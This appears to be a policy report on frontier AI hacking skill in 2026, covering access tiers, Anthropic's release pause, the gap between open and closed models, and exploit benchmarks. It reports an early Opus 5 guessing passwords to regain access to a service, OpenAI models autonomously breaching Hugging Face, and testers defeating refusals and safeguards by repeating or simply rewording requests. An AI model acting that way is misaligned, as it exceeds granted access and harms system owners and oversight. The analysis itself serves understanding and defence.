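| Model at the higher level | Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specialised for security |

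Both companies reserve the most dangerous work for the higher access level. The difference between levels can be large, since Daybreak Blue refuses nearly all the advanced requests that Daybreak Red completes. Anthropic's rules in particular leave independent researchers worse off than companies. A researcher can confirm that a flaw is real but cannot use the model to write the exploit that might persuade a sceptical maintainer that it is serious.

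Checking applicants also has limits. When the export controls obliged Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals in June, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody. An organisation that passes every check may still employ someone dishonest, or lose a password to an intruder who then has the same access. Verification reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but the company still has to monitor what verified users do with it.

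### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

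Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purposes were to secure the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' and users' intentions. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, which could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

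The release pause addresses misuse more directly, and it shows that the forms of restraint depend on one another. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it to sell Fable 5 to everyone, so when they fall behind its models, the only safe course is to delay release. The delay to pretraining addresses a risk that classifiers cannot, because anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the classifiers.

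Limiting internal use also addresses the risk that a capable model will break rules without being asked to. When an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, which restrictions on public access would not have prevented.

Anthropic made sacrifices to pause the release of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

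Anthropic's release pause is still self-imposed. The company decides when its classifiers are good enough, and Amodei's account of the pause includes neither a date nor a test that they must pass. The pause also covers only new models, so it doesn't address concerns that the safeguards on existing ones are too weak.

### Whether to build the skill at all

Some people would go further and say that a company should not build a model with this skill at all. Every safeguard described so far can fail. Anthropic itself thinks that no model can be fully resistant to jailbreaks, someone may steal the model's parameters, and a verified user may be dishonest. If an attack on one large infrastructure supplier could affect 100 million people, even a small chance of failure may be too much.

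The closest thing to a public campaign for this view is a protest against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut to demand a ban on the practice. The ban would not target hacking models specifically, but it would slow the general progress that produces hacking skill.

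The usual reply is that a model that gets better at reading code, forming hypotheses and working for hours with a debugger also gets better at finding security flaws, whether or not anyone wants it to. Anthropic explains the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 this way. If this is right, a company cannot improve everything else about a model without also making it better at hacking.

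That reply makes the demand much bigger but does not refute it. Someone who thinks the skill is too dangerous to exist can accept the reply and conclude that companies should stop making more capable models of any kind. Amodei rejects this conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

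Of Amodei's reasons, the first is the hardest to reconcile with his own proposals. He wants democratic governments to regulate the pace of AI development and the United States to seek agreement with China on safety. If governments can agree to slow down and check that others are doing so, a halt seems more feasible than he suggests. He could answer that a slowdown requires less of each country than a halt and that countries would gain less by cheating. His third reason, that companies can build AI safely, depends partly on classifiers that he had just described as below the standard his next models need.

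## The case for wide access, and how long a restricted lead lasts

Critics of restricted access argue that it burdens defenders more than attackers. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June 2026, which left out nearly everyone who runs or maintains software. A defender outside the project who wants help analysing an attack has to show the model the same commands and exploits an attacker would write, so a misuse classifier may well block the request. A determined attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without any classifier.

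### Hugging Face's response to an intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with AI of its own. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

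Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. It does show that a safeguard can fail the victim of an attack when they most need help. Anthropic's rules that month allowed people to use its models to read logs and respond to intrusions, though its safeguards raised some false alarms. Hugging Face did not name the models it tried, so those rules may not have applied. But a rule that permits this work is little help if the classifier enforcing it reacts to the exploits in the log.

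The case is weaker evidence that attackers will switch to open-weight models, because no criminal did so here. Hugging Face said on 16 July that its attacker, whoever that was, was not bound by any usage policy. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing without the usual classifiers.

GLM-5.2 was also less capable than the best closed models, but it was good enough for the job. The incident therefore supports giving defenders dependable access to a competent model for analysis, but it shows little about whether they need one that can write browser exploits. Verified access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. The intruder moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend, which left no time to apply. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging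 Face's site, advises security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they need it.

A self-hosted model also sends no data back to its developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it, as AISI notes. Privacy matters here because the logs of an intrusion can contain passwords and customers' records. But self-hosting is harder for a small hospital than for Hugging Face, whose business is AI models. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of that summer from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires very expensive hardware. A hospital could rent access from a hosting company, but would then lose some of the privacy.

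### Maintainers, small organisations and other countries

Epoch AI reports that curl's developers had used several AI scanners before Glasswing, and that their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than those tools had. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, so the small models are not necessarily as useful. Still, if other well-tested projects resemble curl, maintainers without the restricted model may be missing fewer flaws than advocates of wide access assume. Mythos Preview does raise fewer false alarms, so access to it would save them time.

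Cost may also keep small organisations out, but they would probably have more trouble finding people to check vulnerability reports and write patches. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic set groups of AI agents to search 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million. Johnson writes that few organisations have the budget for this kind of research. That seems too pessimistic, because 27 million tokens would cost between $675 and $3,375 at Mythos Preview's prices.

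Access has also depended on where a defender is. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American, and the June expansion reached a little over 15 countries. When the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return later that month, some US organisations got access first. A power company elsewhere could therefore lose its best security tool because of a US government decision, whereas nobody can switch off an open-weight model it has already downloaded. It is unclear how many successful attacks this unequal access has led to.

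### What attackers can download

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had overtaken the debate about restricting Anthropic's Mythos model. The safeguards on these open-weight models were weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task from AISI, but the testers got past this by asking again.

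Uren's conclusion about skill was premature. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found the model capable of serious offensive work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested it on security fixes that Firefox's developers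 had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### The reply: months of delay are worth having

Supporters of restriction generally accept that open-weight models will catch up, but argue that a few months can be enough to patch the most important software. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders.

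They also point out that nobody can recall a model's parameters after release. The developer can no longer ban users, and anyone with the parameters can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A company that waits can still release its model later. But waiting can also do permanent harm if attackers exploit flaws that a wider group of defenders would have found.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has doubted that the delay mattered much. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month or so after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. After a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely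 stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but he said he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

The release of GLM-5.3 cannot be used to judge what a leak in April would have done, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for about five months before GLM-5.3 appeared. If September was quiet, that head start may partly explain why.

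### How Epoch AI measures the gap

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compare models on the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for security. The index combines many benchmarks, including ones that only some of the models have taken. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

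expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above, 88%. A high score on a hard benchmark therefore raises the estimate of C more than the same score on an easy one.

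Epoch AI's general index includes almost no security tests, so the researchers added 34 and estimated the difficulty of all the benchmarks together. They then held the benchmark values fixed and re-estimated each model's capability from its security scores alone, choosing the capability value that brought the expected scores closest to the real ones. Finally, they rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

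GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scores 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it was about six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mythos Preview scores 165, and the leading closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171.

The estimate is rough. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Most benchmarks in the first version of the index measured how well a model builds exploits, so the gap could be different for analysing an intrusion. Converting points into months adds uncertainty. In June Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

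AISI reached a similar figure with its own tests of GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. In one of these, "The Last Ones", it matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models, so the gap has narrowed.

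### Why other measurements give three months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looks for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December, matches Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report a four-month gap in the spring on Epoch AI's own general index.

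| Source | Skill | Open-weight model | Gap | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Between release dates |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | Between release dates |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Back from October 2026 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months | Average over the period |
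| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Back from 3 December 2026 |

Part of the difference is probably real, because open-weight models are further behind on some skills than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, so long lags also occur outside security.

The comparisons also involve different models. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, too late for Lee and Barry to include it. A cyber score for that model could shorten the gap they found.

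The length of the gap also depends on the dates chosen. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed. Lee and Barry counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had been out since mid-September at the latest. If they had counted from its release, their gap would have been at least a month shorter.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, which may explain some of the difference.

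The cyber figure is more relevant for planning defences, but it doesn't directly measure how long a restricted lead lasts, because such a lead starts when chosen defenders receive a model, which may be well before the public does. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April, and six months later GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI. On that measure, Glasswing's members probably kept their lead for at least six months.

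### Whether the lead is long enough to patch

Anthropic gives maintainers up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. If Glasswing's members found a flaw on their first day and the maintainers took all 135 days, a lead of six to seven months would leave users roughly two months to install the patch. A lead of 93 days would end six weeks before the details were due, and a lead of 64 days would be shorter than the ordinary 90-day period.

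Almost seven months after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies that own their code move much faster, so a lead of this length can protect browsers and large cloud services, which make up much of the most important software. No lead measured so far is long enough to protect a hospital that takes two years to install a patch, although a delay does give its suppliers time to prepare.

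### Cheaper models

Attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model that matches the frontier. XBOW, a security company, found that several mid-tier models, including GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, now perform strongly on many hacking tasks. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, told Johnson that the main change is the lower price of a useful model, more than these models catching up. Half a year earlier, a cheap model would lose track of a long task, so giving it more time didn't help. Now a user can run one repeatedly until it outperforms a more expensive model.

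On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user could therefore make 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of solving a harder task on each independent attempt, 44 attempts would give it about a 90% chance (1 − 0.95^44) of succeeding at least once. Repetition is especially useful in hacking because the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded by whether the exploit works. It does not help with tasks that are entirely beyond the model, and failed attempts on a real network could alert its defenders.

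XBOW's results also show how quickly a high level of skill becomes ordinary. GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests. GPT-5.5 missed 10%, and by August it was only a near-frontier model. Without a website's source code, which outside attackers seldom have, GPT-5.5 did better than an earlier version had done with the code.

This weakens the case for restriction, because comparing only the best models overstates how far behind a patient attacker is. The same low prices help small defenders, who can scan their own code many times for the cost of one search with a frontier model. But they still have to act on the results, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

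### The dispute over Kimi K3

How long future leads last depends partly on how followers catch up. Moonshot was showing Kimi K3 publicly by 20 July 2026, and the model came close enough to the American models to start a dispute about whether the company had built it by copying the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Training one model to imitate another's outputs, called distillation, can save a follower much of the work of discovering how to solve hard problems.

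In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) takes Moonshot's side. 佘 reports that the company denies K3 was a distilled copy and attributes the improvement mainly to original changes to the model's architecture. The article also describes the pressure on Chinese developers in the following months, when Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies took public steps against distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against copying, and Chinese laboratories then released no flagship model for about two months, which some people took as confirmation of distillation. 佘 replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 despite those defences.

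Neither of Moonshot's points rules out copying. A new architecture changes how a model processes text, but Moonshot could still have trained it on another model's answers. K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot can make progress under tighter defences, though the company might have kept outputs it collected earlier. The dates give Moonshot some support, because Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and then again from 1 July, which left little time to collect outputs and train on them before K3 appeared. Moonshot could still have copied Fable 5 in a late stage of training, because that takes much less data than pretraining.

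If Moonshot did copy Fable 5, Anthropic shortened its own lead by selling the model to the public. In that case, identity checks and limits on bulk use would preserve a lead better than cyber classifiers, because a rival could copy general coding and reasoning abilities without asking for any exploits. The checks would also make access harder for the independent researchers and small companies who are already at a disadvantage.

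If Moonshot did not copy it, restricting users does little to slow a capable rival, and Xiaomi has already published much of its own training method. A lead would then help only as far as defenders used it to patch flaws before it ended. GLM-5.3 is some evidence for this. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, yet the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to its cyber skill within about six months, though Z.ai may have learned from other companies' public models.

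## Whether cyber skill depends on cyber training

A model that gets better at programming may also get better at hacking, even if its developers never give it a security task. If so, a company that leaves out security tasks gains little safety and gives up whatever the model might have learned from them about repairing flaws. It would have to rely on misuse classifiers and verified access, which work only while the model stays on servers the company controls. If the skill depends on cyber training, a company could sell a strong programming assistant that writes poor exploits, and a regulator could check the list of training tasks.

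Some cyber skills may depend on cyber training more than others. Finding a flaw resembles careful code review, which every laboratory wants its models to do well. But taking control of a browser requires detailed knowledge of memory layouts and defences that few programmers need. Cyber training might also just produce a skill some months before general progress would have.

### Gains without deliberate cyber training

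Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities, which they attribute to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. In the Firefox exercise, their best-known evidence, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, which cost Anthropic about $4,000. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is using, but got no further.

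The 181 exploits show that the model could exploit a few flaws very reliably, not that it could exploit 181 different ones. Anthropic gave it 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and in almost every successful run it picked the same two flaws as the most promising.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider test. They ran their models on about 7,000 places where outside data enters open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level one 150 to 175 times, level two about 100 times, and level three only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels one and two, and reached level five by taking complete control of ten fully patched programs.

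Mythos Preview did more than repeat published attacks. For one flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, an ExploitBench developer quoted by Cheng and colleagues, had once discussed the approach the model used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, but they dismissed it as too complex. No public information described the technique.

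Opus 5 is better evidence, because Anthropic says it did not deliberately train that model on any cybersecurity tasks. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, the number of working exploits in 250 attempts at the Firefox exercise rose from 22 to 131. On ExploitBench, the number of exploits that could run any code the attacker chose rose from 2 to 99. Sonnet 5, a weaker model that Anthropic says also had no targeted cyber training, produced no such exploits on ExploitBench. Exploit skill therefore varied greatly with general ability even without targeted cyber training.

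There are two reasons for caution. Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill, and if it did the same to Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's gain may come from ending that effort. Anthropic also trained Opus 5 partly on text that other models generated. If a model with strong hacking skill wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned from it without anyone choosing it as security training.

### What Anthropic's hiring leaves unresolved

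In January 2026, three months before it presented Mythos Preview, Anthropic was recruiting for a Cybersecurity RL team whose environments would go into production training runs. The advertisement was about secure coding and repair. In April, Carlini and colleagues denied that Anthropic had explicitly trained the model for the abilities they described, mainly finding and exploiting flaws. That denial would still be true if the model had been trained to repair memory errors, so the advertisement does not contradict it.

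That practice could nevertheless have taught the model to exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If some of those improvements came from repair environments, the exploit skill was a side effect of cyber training rather than of general progress. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which goes further than what Anthropic itself said.

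The dates are weak evidence either way. Someone hired through the January advertisement could hardly have influenced a model that partners were using before 7 April, but people already on the team could have.

Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. This is harder to reconcile with its hiring, because by July 2026 it had been recruiting for this work for at least six months. The environments may have been used for other models, or for none that the company had released. Anthropic may also count secure coding as ordinary coding. If so, Opus 5 did get some of the practice that the Cybersecurity RL team exists to provide, and its skill did not emerge entirely without cyber training.

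Even a model trained without security environments is exposed to security material, because Anthropic collects training text from public websites, which contain decades of bug reports, patches and explanations of old exploits. So "no cyber training" can only mean that the model wasn't deliberately trained on security tasks. Anthropic could clear up most of the uncertainty by publishing the number and type of security tasks in each model's training, as Xiaomi did when it reported a 4% share for cyber tasks.

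### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic ran Opus 5 and Mythos 5 through the same tests with the safeguards switched off.

| Test | Result counted | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets under complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts reaching at least register control, of 250 | 172 | 218 | 225 |
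| Firefox 147 | Working exploits, of 250 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench | Average capabilities shown, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench | Exploits that run arbitrary code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The OSS-Fuzz test, which Anthropic named after Google's service, is the only one of the four that requires the model to find a flaw without being told anything about it. The version used for Opus 5 had about 830 entry points in 228 projects. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network with monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges. On ExploitGym, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "approaching Mythos 5" with a two-hour limit per attempt.

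Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz scores support this. However, if about a fifth of the targets have no flaw that a model can reach, even a model better at finding flaws could not have scored higher than these two.

Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox exercise, but there the models receive the crashes at the start, so it hardly tests their ability to find bugs. It is more useful for showing where Opus 5 falls behind. Opus 5 reached at least register control in 218 attempts and turned 131 of them (60%) into working exploits. Mythos 5 turned 221 of 225 such attempts into exploits (98%), and Opus 4.8 only 22 of 172 (13%). Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equally good at reaching register control, and most of the difference between them came in turning that control into a working exploit.

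If we treat this as an experiment in which Mythos 5 had cyber training and Opus 5 did not, cyber training would add almost nothing to finding flaws and a good deal to finishing an exploit. That reading has some support. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, so if exploit skill followed general ability alone, the two models should exploit flaws about equally well.

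But it is not established that Mythos 5 had any cyber training, since Anthropic's statement covers only Opus 5. The two models also differ in other ways. In June Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, and it sells Opus as a separate class of model. Any difference in size, data or length of training could produce a difference in exploits.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either, yet the model produced a working Firefox exploit in about 72% of attempts, against 52% for Opus 5. Mythos Preview was therefore already more than halfway from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 without explicit training in hacking. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development. If the company did add cyber training between the two, the benefit on its own tests was small.

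### ExploitGym and the effect of giving up

Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym from 898 real, since-patched flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It then has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and retrieve a secret string. A second agent reads the record to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

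The researchers first tested each agent with the standard defences, such as the shuffling of memory addresses, switched off. They then switched the defences on and had each agent retry the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 104 |
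| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 118 |

No model could solve all 898 tasks, because many of the flaws cannot be turned into working exploits. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of them are probably exploitable. If 65% are, about 584 tasks are solvable, and Mythos Preview solved 27% of those.

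Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found from its records that it often decided early on that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and used about a fifth as many model calls.

Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill may explain this. The early stopping doesn't prove it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early too. If the training taught Opus 4.7 to give up, the model may still have the knowledge, and a user could try to recover it by telling the model to keep going. Some of ExploitBench's runs test this kind of encouragement by prompting a model to continue whenever it stops before its budget runs out. The prompts raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 capabilities to 10.14, but Opus 5 may have been less prone to quitting than Opus 4.7.

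Refusals can also lower a model's ExploitGym score, so a low score does not always mean that the model lacks the skill. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks for safety reasons and GLM-5.1 declined 23, even though the researchers had access without the companies' usual filters.

Persistence also matters among the top-scoring models. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first 30 minutes and levelled off at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits after two hours, with no clear plateau. Working for hours without losing track also helps with long coding tasks, so this result fits Anthropic's explanation that the skill came partly from greater autonomy.

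Mythos Preview exploited 12 kernel flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 22, while no other model exploited more than one. The two models came from different companies but appeared within weeks of each other, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be general progress, but OpenAI also recruits people for cyber-specific training, so both companies may have been giving their models similar practice.

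### Why exploiting could leap while finding crept up

In its June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI found a clear leap in exploiting vulnerabilities and a much less certain one in finding them. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index made up mostly of exploit tests, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had doubted any leap because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equally good, or because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

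Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used its count of the serious flaws that well-known organisations published. That count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been given Glasswing's credits. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is a better judge of which flaws are serious.

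A sudden leap in one skill looks like the result of new training, but general progress can produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model must get 20 steps right in a row to build an exploit and 3 to find a flaw, and that each step has the same chance of success, p:

chance of finishing = p^(number of steps)

If p, the chance of success at each step, rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of finding the flaw in three steps rises from 51% (0.8^3) to 86% (0.95^3). The chance of completing the exploit in twenty steps rises from about 1% (0.8^20) to about 36% (0.95^20). The same improvement at each step therefore multiplies the chance of finding the flaw by about 1.7 and the chance of completing the exploit by about 31. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and a model can often retry one that fails, but the arithmetic shows that a leap like the one on Firefox does not require special training.

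If this explanation is right, scores should grow more smoothly on a test that gives credit for partial progress. Cheng and colleagues have a test close to this, in which models try to steal simulated money from smart contracts (blockchain programs that hold funds) and are scored on the total they take. That total doubled about every 1.1 months for Anthropic's models before Opus 4.5, and about every 0.7 months since then. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-highest model, and the researchers place it on the faster trend. However, the newer test contains only 12 contracts, so one or two large ones can change the total substantially.

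Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview could be more informative than any of these comparisons between models. The early version matched GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, and the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members in April was much stronger. If Anthropic trained the model only on general coding and reasoning tasks between the two versions, the improvement would be very good evidence that cyber training is unnecessary.

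### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a series of models on cyber ranges, where the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly disappears. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first model to finish "The Last Ones". ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports a retest of a newer version a month later, and Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings on Opus 5.

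| Range | Setting | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Opus 4.6: 16 steps on average. Early Mythos Preview: 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 attempts. Newer Mythos Preview: finished 6 of 10. Opus 5: finished 8 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview: finished 3 of 10. Opus 5: 3 of 5 flags at best |
| Doing Life | Similar to The Last Ones, with basic defences, 23 steps | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5: step 21 at best. Opus 5: step 22 at best |
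| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol: never finished. GPT-6 Astra: finished all 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra: finished all 12 |

AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly secured company network from the inside. Ten attempts are too few to rank them more finely. On Doing Life, Opus 5 got furthest in its best run but completed fewer steps on average than the other two. AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5.

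Results on the ranges probably differ from those on the exploit tests because the two require different work. AISI builds the ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker mostly needs to explore patiently, keep track of what it has learned and link many ordinary steps together. A capable general agent can do that without inventing a browser exploit. Leaving cyber training out of Opus 5 seems to have provided no protection against this type of attack, which is a realistic threat to a small hospital.

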